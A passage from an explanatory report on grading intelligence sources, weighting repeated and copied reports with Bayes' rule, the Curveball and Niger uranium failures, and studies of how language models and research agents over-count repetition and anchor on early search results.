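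likelihood ratio = odds after the report ÷ odds before the report

The same B2 rating can reflect strong evidence or hardly any, depending on how probable the claim was before the report. Samet's captains gave B2 a probability of 81 percent, or odds of about 4.3 to 1. If the claim started at 50 percent, the report multiplied its odds by about 4.3, which is the likelihood ratio. If it started at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, the ratio is about 17. If it started at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, the ratio is about 1.1, and the report added almost nothing.

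The 81 percent is also only the captains' opinion. To measure the actual rate, a service would have to check many old B2 reports and count how many were true, preferably separately for each kind of claim. It would also have to know what other evidence the grader used to choose the 2. If the grader chose it because the report agreed with a satellite image, and the system then adds that image as separate evidence, the system counts the image twice.

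People handle unreliable sources badly even when they know exactly how reliable each source is. In *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, Johnson (1974) gave 22 enlisted men, recently trained to interpret images, a series of problems about two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. In each problem, the experimenter drew balls from one urn and gave the result to an agent, who reported the colors without knowing which urn they came from. Some agents lied, and the men knew how often each agent told the truth. The men had to decide which urn the balls had more likely come from and give the odds.

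Suppose that one urn has 95 red balls and 5 blue, the other has the reverse, and the agent reports one red ball. If the agent always tells the truth, the mostly red urn is 19 times as likely as the other. If the agent tells the truth only 60 percent of the time, a report of red can mean a true red or a false blue, and the calculation has to include both:

- **If the urn is mostly red:** 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59
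- **If the urn is mostly blue:** 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.41

The likelihood ratio is 0.59 ÷ 0.41, or about 1.4. The report has lost nearly all its value as evidence, because an agent who is right about 60 percent of the time is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

Of the 21 men whose answers Johnson analyzed, 20 described a simpler method, in which they worked out the odds as if the report were true and multiplied them by the agent's reliability. For this example, that gives 19 × 0.60, or 11.4, which is about eight times too high. Their answers fitted this description. When the rule was applied to each man's own odds for a truthful agent, the results had an average correlation of 0.80 with his answers, compared with 0.31 for the correct calculation.

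The men's overall results were better than this suggests because two errors partly canceled out. They usually inferred too little from strong evidence, then discounted it too little for unreliability. With the least reliable agent, however, their odds were generally too high. A grader should therefore lower a report's weight much faster than its reliability falls, especially when the report would be strong evidence if true.

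Johnson's calculation also assumes that the agent lies equally often whichever urn is in use, but real sources often lie about particular things. Suppose the ministry would announce a missile strike after 90 percent of real strikes and after 60 percent of accidents that embarrassed it. Its announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, even if most of what it says about other subjects is true. Neither its letter grade nor its overall accuracy would show this.

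### Grades from language models

Recent studies have tested language models on judgments close to those in the Admiralty Code, with mixed results. Rating news outlets is the task most like assigning the code's letter grade for a source. Quattrociocchi (2025) had models label outlets as reliable or unreliable, assign each a political orientation and justify the verdict with keywords. This let researchers compare both the models' answers and their reasons with structured human evaluations. A reliability label applies to an outlet in general, so it cannot show whether a particular report is true.

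Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, split the assessment of reliability into six criteria that experts had designed. Three experts and a model applied these criteria to 352 Italian news articles, producing 6,081 annotations. The model agreed well with the experts on three of the six criteria. Separate ratings give a reader more to check than a single verdict does, and they show which parts of the judgment still need a person.

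Models did worse when researchers asked them for one overall judgment of credibility. *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation* compared model and human ratings of search results. Under certain conditions, the models gave reasonable estimates of whether a page was useful and whether it supported a treatment, but their credibility ratings showed "almost no agreement" with human ones. The instructions for credibility combined the page's purpose, correctness, expertise, authority and trustworthiness in a single grade. Such a grade mixes judgments of the source and its content, which the Admiralty Code is meant to keep separate, and people could reasonably weigh the parts differently. Low agreement with human graders therefore does not always mean the model is wrong, since people also disagree with each other, as the officers did with their instructors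 about half the numbers.

A model must also identify the right source before grading it. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) tested 13 models on 43 news articles in which trained students had marked every sourced statement. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80 percent accuracy at finding these statements. *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (2026), also from Santa Clara, reports that all the models did well at naming the source and its type, but that the best score for identifying the article's justification for using a source was 56 percent. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores may understate current systems' abilities. The task remains relevant because a grader who cannot tell why a source would know something has little basis for judging the source's access to the information.

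If a system has applied the code properly, its B2 means the same as a human grader's. According to pangearesearch's newsletter *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, that means the source has a strong record, the information is consistent with other reporting, and nobody has yet confirmed it independently. But a model can also write B2 without checking any of this, and the rating will look the same. It may have taken the letter from the outlet's general reputation in its training data and the number from how plausible the sentence sounds.

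A B2 also does not give the probability that the claim is true. To estimate that, someone would have to check how many of the system's past B2 claims held up. Until then, a reader should want to see the original source, the earlier reports that earned it a B, and the documents the system compared before choosing a 2. If the system cannot produce a record of earlier reports, the source's correct grade is F.

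Developers could also test whether the system makes two separate judgments by removing the source's name and asking for the number again, or by keeping the report and changing the name. If the number changes when only the name does, the system is counting the source twice. This test is easier to run on a system than on human graders, because a system can grade the report afresh each time, while people cannot easily forget who sent it.

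A careful grade can still be attached to the wrong claim. Suppose a source graded B had supplied the cargo information in the Chinese ship case. The B would have applied only to what the source reported. The chatbot inferred that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components, and copying the B onto that claim would have misled commanders about where it came from. The inference needed its own grade, which would have been F without a record of how often the chatbot had been right about cargo.

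## Repeated reports and independent confirmation

Three of the five depot reports give a missile as the cause and two give an accident, so a simple vote would favor the missile. But the news agency and the social media channel only repeated the ministry's claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this changes the answer.

### The depot calculation

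Under Bayes' rule, the odds after a set of reports are the odds before them multiplied by each report's likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a missile struck the depot. The reader gives reports A, B and C a ratio of 3 each, meaning that each is three times as probable if a missile struck as if none did. The satellite finding (D) gets 1/4 and the worker's account (E) gets 1/2, because both are more probable after an accident. If all five reports are independent, the odds are:

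3 × 3 × 3 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 27/8

Odds of 27 to 8 correspond to a probability of 27/35, or about 77 percent.

Now suppose that B and C are pure copies. Once the ministry had made its statement, the agency would have repeated it, and the channel would have repeated the agency, whether or not a missile had struck. B and C then each have a ratio of 1, and the odds of a missile fall to 3 to 8, a probability of about 27 percent. The five texts are the same in both cases, but an accident is now more likely than a missile.

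The first calculation is valid only if the reports are independent once the cause is fixed. For the first two reports, this means:

P(A and B | missile) = P(A | missile) × P(B | missile)

The same equation must also hold if there was no missile. Two honest witnesses to a strike will usually agree, which is consistent with the rule because the strike explains their agreement. The rule fails when witnesses agree for some other reason, such as a shared press release, interpreter or motive to lie.

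Many reports fall between these extremes. Suppose the agency called its own contacts before publishing, and would have run the ministry's claim 90 percent of the time if the claim was true and 60 percent if it was false. Given the ministry's statement, the agency's report has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Copying can also make the evidence for an accident look stronger than it is. If the worker had only repeated the satellite finding after seeing it on television, E would add nothing.

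| How the reader treats the reports | Odds of a missile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 27 to 8 | 77% |
| B and C are pure copies | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| B made some checks, C is a pure copy | 4.5 to 8 | 36% |
| B and C copied A, and E copied D | 3 to 4 | 43% |

A reader who cannot find out whether the agency made those calls could give a range of 27 to 36 percent. Even this may be too high, because the probability falls to 16 percent if B and C are pure copies and the ministry's statement has the ratio of 1.5 worked out earlier instead of 3.

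In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how quickly repeated reports lose value. In their model, each report is right 65 percent of the time, and several reports come from one source with some noise added. If the correlation between the reports' errors is 0.3, a second report that agrees with the first adds about 53 percent as much evidence as an independent one, and a third adds 18 percent. At a correlation of 0.6, the second adds 24 percent and the third only 3 percent. Further reports can at best reveal exactly what the source said.

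### Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. This judgment depended largely on a claim that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile laboratories. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq (2005), part of an official inquiry into the failure, traced the claim almost entirely to one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball.

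Germany's intelligence service controlled access to Curveball and passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The agency then circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials considered themselves a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The CIA could not question him until March 2004, when he failed to explain contradictions in his story. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the laboratories. The CIA concluded that he had made up his reports and suspected he had done so to get asylum.

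The number of reports probably made the case look stronger than it was. The commission observed that frequent reports on one topic in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source. A reader who mistakenly treated 100 such reports as independent, and gave each a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, would multiply the odds by nearly 14,000.

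Analysts also believed that three other people had confirmed the story, each in a single report. One was another asylum seeker, who contradicted his own account in October 2003. The second had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. The third described equipment on trucks and railway cars, but the public version of the commission's report omits the details about him. The estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources" without revealing that one man had supplied nearly all the reports.

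The commission did not find that these people had copied Curveball, and the CIA found no evidence that the exile group had directed him. But reports with separate origins are not necessarily independent, because asylum seekers who know that Western governments want news of hidden weapons have a common reason to supply it, even if they never meet.

Other apparent confirmation concerned details that would have been true whether or not the laboratories existed. A December 2002 CIA memo noted that intelligence had confirmed the existence and layout of facilities that Curveball described. A CIA officer who doubted him objected that this showed only that he had been there, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public sources. The correct details therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one for the claim about weapons. The memo also cited foreign services that considered Curveball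 credible, but their opinions of the same witness were not further evidence of laboratories.

The memo also listed as confirmation a claim that American contractors had replicated the design and that "it works". The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg looked into this claim and concluded that nobody had built a mock-up or produced any biological agent. He found that the drawings shown at the United Nations were apparently all that anyone had prepared (Aftergood, 2006, *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*).

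Analysts dismissed evidence against Curveball more easily. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories used. Some analysts suggested that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive American intelligence. After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and Curveball said that parts shown in photographs were similar to those he had described. The trailers looked like physical proof of his story, but analysts were again relying partly on him to interpret them. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

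The fabrication warning about the exile group's source failed because nobody had attached it to his original report, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognize that the report was his. His claim returned to finished intelligence in July 2002, then appeared in the October estimate and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A synthesis system with the same gap would keep using a claim after its source had withdrawn it.

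The commission described a similar failure over uranium. The CIA had three reports of an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger, and in October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the alleged deal. When the CIA finally examined the documents, it agreed with international inspectors that the documents were forged and concluded that the three earlier reports had been based on them. The reports and the documents were therefore one piece of false evidence, and the CIA recalled all three reports.

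A senior CIA officer who knew of the doubts about Curveball told the commission he had assumed other evidence supported the claim and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". Listing the number of original sources beside the claim might have corrected that assumption, though it would not have shown that Curveball was lying. The commission also blamed strong expectations about Iraq, which made analysts too willing to accept one man's account.

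### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Attribution sometimes makes copying obvious, as when a news agency writes "the ministry said", but copiers often leave it out, especially online. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) describes rumors that spread across many sources, such as the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. If the sources have published on enough other subjects, a computer can look for statistical signs that one copies another.

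*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method that relies on shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often give the same correct answer, but a question can have many wrong answers, so two independent sources will rarely choose the same wrong one. A shared mistake therefore suggests that the sources are not independent.

Suppose that a source working independently is wrong 20 percent of the time, that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80 percent of its entries. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2² ÷ 100, or 0.0004. If one source copies the other, the probability is:

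0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004 = 0.16008

One shared wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. Under the same assumptions, a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement by 0.2.

The method needs to know which answers are wrong to find the copiers, but it also needs to find the copiers to judge which answers are wrong. It gets around this by improving rough estimates in rounds:

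1. It estimates the probability that each pair of sources is dependent, starting from a guess about how accurate the sources are.
2. It counts the support for each answer and reduces the vote of any source that may have copied. If three sources agree, each pair has a 40 percent chance of being dependent, and copiers copy 80 percent of their entries, the three votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46. Their total is 2.14 instead of 3.
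3. It estimates each source's accuracy as the average probability that its answers are true. A source with accuracy *A* gets a voting weight of ln(*nA* ÷ (1 − *A*)), where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. The method reduces this weight for suspected copying.
4. It uses the new results to estimate copying again, and repeats the process until the accuracy estimates settle or the chosen answers start to alternate.

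In a small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about everyone, while the fourth and fifth mostly copy errors from the third. A majority vote gets three researchers wrong. The method initially assigns an 87 percent probability to copying between the first and second sources, because they agree about three people. Once it classifies those shared answers as true, the probability falls to 18 percent. Discounting the copiers gives the right employer for four researchers, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the fifth.

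Dong and colleagues also tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Voting produced the right list for 71 percent of these books, adjusting for copying raised this to 83 percent, and also adjusting for accuracy raised it to 87 percent. Treating similar author lists as partial support for each other brought it to 89 percent. Popularity was a poor guide, since a vote among ten heavily copied bookstores was right only 58 percent of the time.

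Estimating sources' accuracy without checking for copying can give worse results than a simple vote, as it did in simulations where most sources were copiers. If many sources repeat an error, it looks true, and those sources then look accurate and gain more weight. An analyst who gives a source credit for confirmed reports could make the same mistake if the confirmations were copies.

The method also fails when deceptive sources don't fit its assumptions. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources and added falsifiers that tried to replace a true answer with a false one. Even 1,000 copiers failed if they copied everything from one bad source. But when the copiers filled half of their other entries with random answers, they looked independent, and six falsifiers were enough. Four were enough when the source they copied was accurate about everything except the targeted answer and they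 copied 80 percent of its other entries. Propaganda networks that publish in bulk could exploit both weaknesses by mixing their lies with unrelated or accurate material.

Dong and colleagues designed the method for stable facts, such as a book's authors, and for sources that overlap on many questions. The depot case involves only one disputed event, so estimating copying would require the sources' past claims. For a single news event, finding out who spoke to whom is likely to be more useful.

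### Repetition and source preferences in language models

A language model that reads the five depot reports does not automatically apply anything like Bayes' rule. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, choose between conflicting facts from different sources. The models had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

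The researchers built 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible facts about 373 invented people, organizations and other entities, such as two birth dates for the same person. Each fact appeared in a small table, and the model had to choose between the two. Invented facts and source names kept the models from relying on what they had learned about real ones. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favor a particular position.

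They measured preference by comparing each model's probabilities with and without source names:

source preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A with no sources named)

If a model assigns a birth date a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 70 percent when a government agency supports that date and a social media user gives a different one, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over the whole dataset.

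The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had a weak effect. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the models usually expressed the same preferences more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, though, the stated preference was the opposite of the one that had guided their answers.

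A general preference for government sources is risky when a government has a reason to lie, as the ministry may in the depot case. Schuster and colleagues described the models' preferences without recommending them.

They then set one government source against social media sources in three ways:

- **Two users, two tables.** Two social media users each gave the same answer in a separate table. Preferences moved by an average of 33.9 points, and every model favored the social media answer.
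- **Two users, one table.** The same two users appeared above a single table. Preferences moved by only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the government.
- **One user, two tables.** A single user's table appeared twice. Preferences moved by 30.0 points, and every model again favored the social media answer.

The models reacted much more to a second copy of one user's table than to a second user's name, even though only the second user could provide new evidence. In most cases they even preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared once.

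Prompting helped only a little. The researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let "simple repetition" influence them. This strengthened the original preferences but in most cases did not restore the original order.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of the smallest Gemma model so that, when a table appeared twice, it gave the same probabilities as the unchanged original did when the table appeared once. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training reduced repetition bias from 45.9 points to 9.55, a fall of 79.2 percent, in contests between a government source and an unnamed one. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. In contests between government and social media, the bias fell by 78.3 percent. The training had used only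 newspapers and named people as sources, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source.

These results come from forced choices between two answers, with no reasoning or written explanation. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose an answer, although the sources gave them no good basis for one, and their source preferences persisted. Even so, a system that writes a paragraph could mention both answers. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on only one small model, and all 13 models are much weaker than current ones.

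Removing duplicate tables would have solved the problem in this experiment, as the researchers acknowledge, but real copies often use different words. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested four models on disputed yes-or-no questions and gave them documents that opposed their initial answers. Several paraphrases of one document changed a model's answer more often than several different documents did, with a gap of 6 to 12 percentage points. A version of Gemini 2.5 changed its answer 63.7 percent of the time with different documents and 75.6 percent of the time with paraphrases. Part of the difference may reflect quality, since an AI model wrote the paraphrases, while most of the web documents contained weak evidence.

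The effect of paraphrases shrank when the model first saw one document on each side. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, different documents then had more influence than paraphrases, but this did not hold consistently for smaller models. Retrieving opposing evidence may therefore reduce repetition bias without removing it. Asking the model what influenced it is less promising, since the same Llama model correctly named the document that most affected its answer on only 26 percent of questions.

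### Tests on newer models

Newer models can combine related reports almost perfectly when told exactly how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models three reports from each of two sources and stated how reliable and how closely related the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers very close to the exact Bayesian ones. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.702 independent reports, and the two models treated them as worth 1.700 and 1.702.

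Two cheaper models, run without extended reasoning, did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three pure copies of a report as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna relied too heavily on the starting probability.

Telling a model to count each source once can also go wrong. In some test cases, three reports shared a source label but had independent errors, so all three were valuable. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 of these cases and discarded good evidence, and their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Haiku's answers worse in these cases, but improved them when the reports were pure copies. Whether to give this instruction should therefore depend on how the reports were made and which model receives it.

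The prompts in *Double counting* supplied the numbers that a real reader would have to discover. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models short scenarios that were closer to ordinary reports. They described who had observed an event, who had passed the report on and how often each observer had been right before. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and measured how often each model's choice changed.

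Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points. Adding another speaker who relied on the same observation moved them by 5.7 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation moved them by another 58.7. This is much better than what Schuster and colleagues found in older Qwen models, though these scenarios also stated where each report came from. Replacing the shared observation with a separate one moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3.

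Models did not always use the relevant information they recognized. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on its choices. The same swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time. In another test, which varied the sources' records and the quality and independence of the evidence, GPT-6 Sol almost ignored independence, which had an effect of only 0.7 points. It may have decided by the sources' records instead. These disputes had no single right answer, so a larger effect is not always better, but a model that ignores independence entirely can be misled by circular reporting.

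In this study, clearer instructions made Qwen3.5-27B rely much more on the sources' records. With the original text, swapping the records moved its choices by 1.0 point. Restating the relevant facts raised this to 25.6 points, and organizing those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still did not use the records, although the rule made its choices depend more on whether the evidence had separate origins.

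These improvements all depend on accurate information about where each report came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing verifies the claim. A source that copies another's report but claims to be an eyewitness could therefore get more weight than it deserves. Models also adopted an error more often when it matched an answer they already found plausible, much as analysts accepted Curveball's story.

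Asking several models the same question does not reliably solve these problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Such matches were more common between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and between models that were individually more accurate. If two chatbots read the same five reports and both blame a missile for the depot fire, their agreement may add almost no evidence beyond the ministry's statement.

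## Which documents a system reads before it writes

The depot calculations assumed that the reader had all five reports. A deep research agent chooses what to read, and it might stop after the ministry's statement, the news agency's story and the social media post. It could then write that a missile struck the depot, according to the ministry, and cite all three pages accurately. Someone checking the citations would find nothing wrong, even though the agent's account left out the satellite finding and the worker's account.

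Evidence selection bias occurs when the documents a system reads point in a different direction from the documents available to it. A small sample can be lopsided by chance, but searching makes the problem worse because each document the system finds influences what it does next. An agent that first reads about a missile may search for more on missile strikes, open pages that mention them and decide that it has enough evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a sampling problem and proposes a way to correct for it.

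### How early finds steer a search

In one experiment, pairs of searches started from the same question, first query and random draws. The search tool favored documents supporting a claim in one search and documents opposing it in the other. By the fourth round, 64 percent of the pairs had produced different queries and 75 percent had selected different sequences of documents. The queries are better evidence of steering because the ranking could affect them only through what the agent had already read.

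Small random differences early in a search change the answer more than later ones do. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions, adding randomness to one step at a time. With moderate randomness in the first step, two runs gave different answers about 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent when the randomness was in the third step. The runs differed more in the facts they reported than in the pages they cited, so the choice of documents explains only part of the variation.

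Newer models are also sensitive to which result comes first. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on invented questions such as who directed a fictional symposium. The first page of results had one document with the right answer, one with a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Listing the wrong document first made nine of the models give the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth was unclear because of missing responses. When the researchers put all the evidence into the prompt instead, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

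When the wrong document was listed first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs in which it opened the right document, but did so in 43 percent of the runs in which it did not. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of runs even after opening the right document. The agents were limited to three searches or page openings in total, so they had little chance to recover from a bad start. Several models declined to choose in most runs, which is reasonable when two short documents contradict each other. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) hypothesizes that agents may treat a high rank as a sign of strong evidence.

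A user's guess can also affect which documents a search returns. In another test, Xiao and Yu added a wrong answer to the question, along with "I'm not sure — can you check?" GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mainly because its searches returned a document with the right answer 41 points less often. Opus 5 and two Claude Sonnet models showed no detectable loss. The search tool matched keywords, so an agent that included the suggested name in its query would get more documents containing that name. A search engine that matched meaning might reduce this effect.

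### Estimating what the unread documents would add

*Search Shapes Conclusions* gives each document a score from −1 to 1. The sign shows which side of a claim the document supports, and the size shows how strongly. The goal is to recover the average score of all documents in the candidate pool. The uncorrected estimate is the average for only the documents the agent opened.

In the depot example, a report scores 1 if it supports a missile and −1 if it supports an accident. Reports A, B and C score 1, and D and E score −1, so the pool average is (3 − 2) ÷ 5, or 0.2. An agent that stops after reading A, B and C gets an average of 1.0. Its sources would seem unanimous, although the available documents are split three to two.

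The correction method, called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), starts with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search from features such as its visible description. It then adjusts the average prediction using the documents that the agent opened:

raw estimate = *m̄* + (1 ÷ *K*) × Σ [(*Y* − *m*) ÷ (*N* × *p* × *s*)]

- ***m̄*** is the average predicted score for the whole pool, including documents the agent never opens.
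- ***Y* − *m*** is the actual score of an opened document minus its predicted score, which shows how wrong the prediction was.
- ***p*** is the probability that the agent would select that document in that round.
- ***s*** is the probability that the search would continue as far as that round.
- ***N*** is the number of documents in the pool, and ***K*** is the maximum number of rounds.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for all the rounds that took place.

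Dividing by *p* gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose, to make up for the many searches that would have missed them. If every document had an equal chance, *N* × *p* would be 1 and this adjustment would have no effect. Dividing by *s* similarly gives more weight to documents found in late rounds. If a search reaches its second round only half the time, the documents it finds there count double.

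Suppose that an agent opens only one depot report. It has a 30 percent chance of choosing each of A, B and C, and a 5 percent chance of choosing each of D and E. The predicted score for every report is 0. The estimate is then:

- **If it opens A, B or C:** 0 + 1 ÷ (5 × 0.30) = 0.67
- **If it opens D or E:** 0 − 1 ÷ (5 × 0.05) = −4

Over many searches, 90 percent of the estimates would be 0.67 and 10 percent would be −4, which average to exactly 0.2. The uncorrected scores would average 0.8. Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor, as long as the recorded probabilities are correct and every document has some chance of being selected.

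But any single estimate can be far off, and −4 is not even a possible average. CESS therefore moves the raw estimate part of the way back toward the prediction:

final estimate = *m̄* + *λ* × (raw estimate − *m̄*)

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to keep. The method also limits results to the range from −1 to 1. With *λ* at 0.5, opening A gives 0.33, and opening D gives −2, which becomes −1. This makes the estimates steadier, but they are no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

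### How well the correction works

The researchers' main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical review questions, with 3,169 candidate studies. A study's score was the probability that it reported a significant increase in an outcome minus the probability that it reported a significant decrease. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched for four rounds. The researchers compared every estimate with the pool average and measured how much the estimate changed when supporting studies came first instead of opposing ones.

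They also connected the method to Open Deep Research, a public agent, and gave the agent 36 debatable claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. They left its planning and writing unchanged but replaced its search tool with one that recorded every document's chance of selection. The main results for this agent use the first two documents it selected in each search.

| Estimate | MS2 error | MS2 change with order | Public agent error | Public agent change with order |
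|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.1743 | 0.2445 | 0.5727 | 0.5849 |
| Prediction alone | 0.2571 | 0 | 0.2404 | 0 |
| Raw correction | 0.1893 | 0.2626 | 0.3053 | 0.1492 |
| CESS | 0.1583 | 0.1481 | 0.2287 | 0.0746 |

On MS2, CESS reduced the error by 9.2 percent and sensitivity to document order by 39.4 percent, compared with averaging the documents read. The raw correction did slightly worse than averaging on both measures, so the method needed the prediction to stabilize it.

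The reductions for the public agent were much larger, at 60.1 percent for error and 87.2 percent for sensitivity to order. Most of this improvement came from the prediction, which would have cut the error by 58 percent on its own, without anything the agent read. An average of two documents is also a weak baseline when most documents score 1 or −1.

CESS did less well in a longer test on PERSPECTRUM, with up to ten rounds. Its error was 0.31, compared with 0.41 for the average of the documents read, but a simpler method, which moved that average toward the typical answer to other questions, had an error of 0.24. CESS was less sensitive to document order than the simpler method, but it put the conclusion in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative) 52 percent of the time, more often than the uncorrected average. The probability correction seems to be better at making estimates stable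 than at making them accurate.

A successful correction also hides how much the order of results changed what the agent read. Suppose one search lists the ministry first, so the agent reads A, B and C, while another lists the satellite analysts first, so the agent reads D, E and A. The documents read average 1.0 in the first case and −0.33 in the second. If CESS corrects both to 0.2, the difference disappears, although the two agents would have written very different reports without the correction. Measuring the effect of order requires running the search both ways and comparing the uncorrected results.

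### Unreachable documents and copied reports

No correction can recover documents that the agent had no chance of opening, such as pages behind a paywall or in a language it never searches. When such documents exist, CESS gives an interval instead of one number. The interval runs from the result if every unreachable document scores −1 to the result if every one scores 1.

If D and E, which make up 40 percent of the depot pool, are unreachable, the remaining 60 percent have an average score of 1. The lowest possible pool average is then 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and the highest is 0.6 + 0.4, or 1.0. The interval from 0.2 to 1.0 accounts for the missing documents, but it can be too wide to be useful. In a simulation in which agents could reach only 3.6 percent of documents on average, the intervals contained all 16,000 true pool averages but covered about 96 percent of the possible range.

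The depot interval has a more serious problem. It lies entirely on the missile side only because equal weights count the ministry's claim three times. If A, B and C share the weight of one report, the pool average changes from 0.2 to −0.33 and favors an accident. With D and E unreachable, the interval then runs from −0.33 to 1.0, so the agent cannot tell which side the pool supports. Xiao and colleagues use equal weights as a convention and allow others, but whoever runs the audit has to identify the copies before adjusting the weights.

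Even a well-weighted average only summarizes the reports in the pool, so it may not match the truth. An average of 0.2 is also not a probability, because it ignores the reports' likelihood ratios.

CESS is hardest to apply to the open web, where nobody can list every relevant document. It also needs the probability that the agent would have chosen each document, which ordinary search tools do not supply. Even a log of opened pages can miss what an agent read. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, found that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all 18 of its reports from search results without opening any pages. For now, CESS is more practical for a closed collection, such as a company archive or an intelligence database, whose owner can control the search tool.

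### Early and repeated evidence

A document that a system opens may not influence its report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* using DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions chosen because agents were likely to make mistakes on them. They tested research agents from Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. They split each agent's visible work into individual claims and steps, then checked which retrieved passages supported the claims.

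The agents relied most heavily on what they found early. They used far fewer passages later in the search, even when the documents they retrieved had become more relevant to the question. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Anchor Effect". Some decline is natural, since a later document can be relevant but repeat what the agent already knows. The decline becomes a problem when a late document contradicts the earlier ones, as would happen if the agent opened the satellite finding fourth.

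The researchers also grouped passages with similar content and compared large groups with small ones. Among the most relevant quarter of groups in each search, the agents ignored 84 percent of the small groups and 74 percent of the large ones. All six systems ignored a larger share of the small groups. The researchers describe this as a preference for repeated evidence, which fits the repetition bias found in models that choose between conflicting tables. Their measure exaggerates the preference, though. They counted a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a group of ten had more chances to be counted than a group of two.

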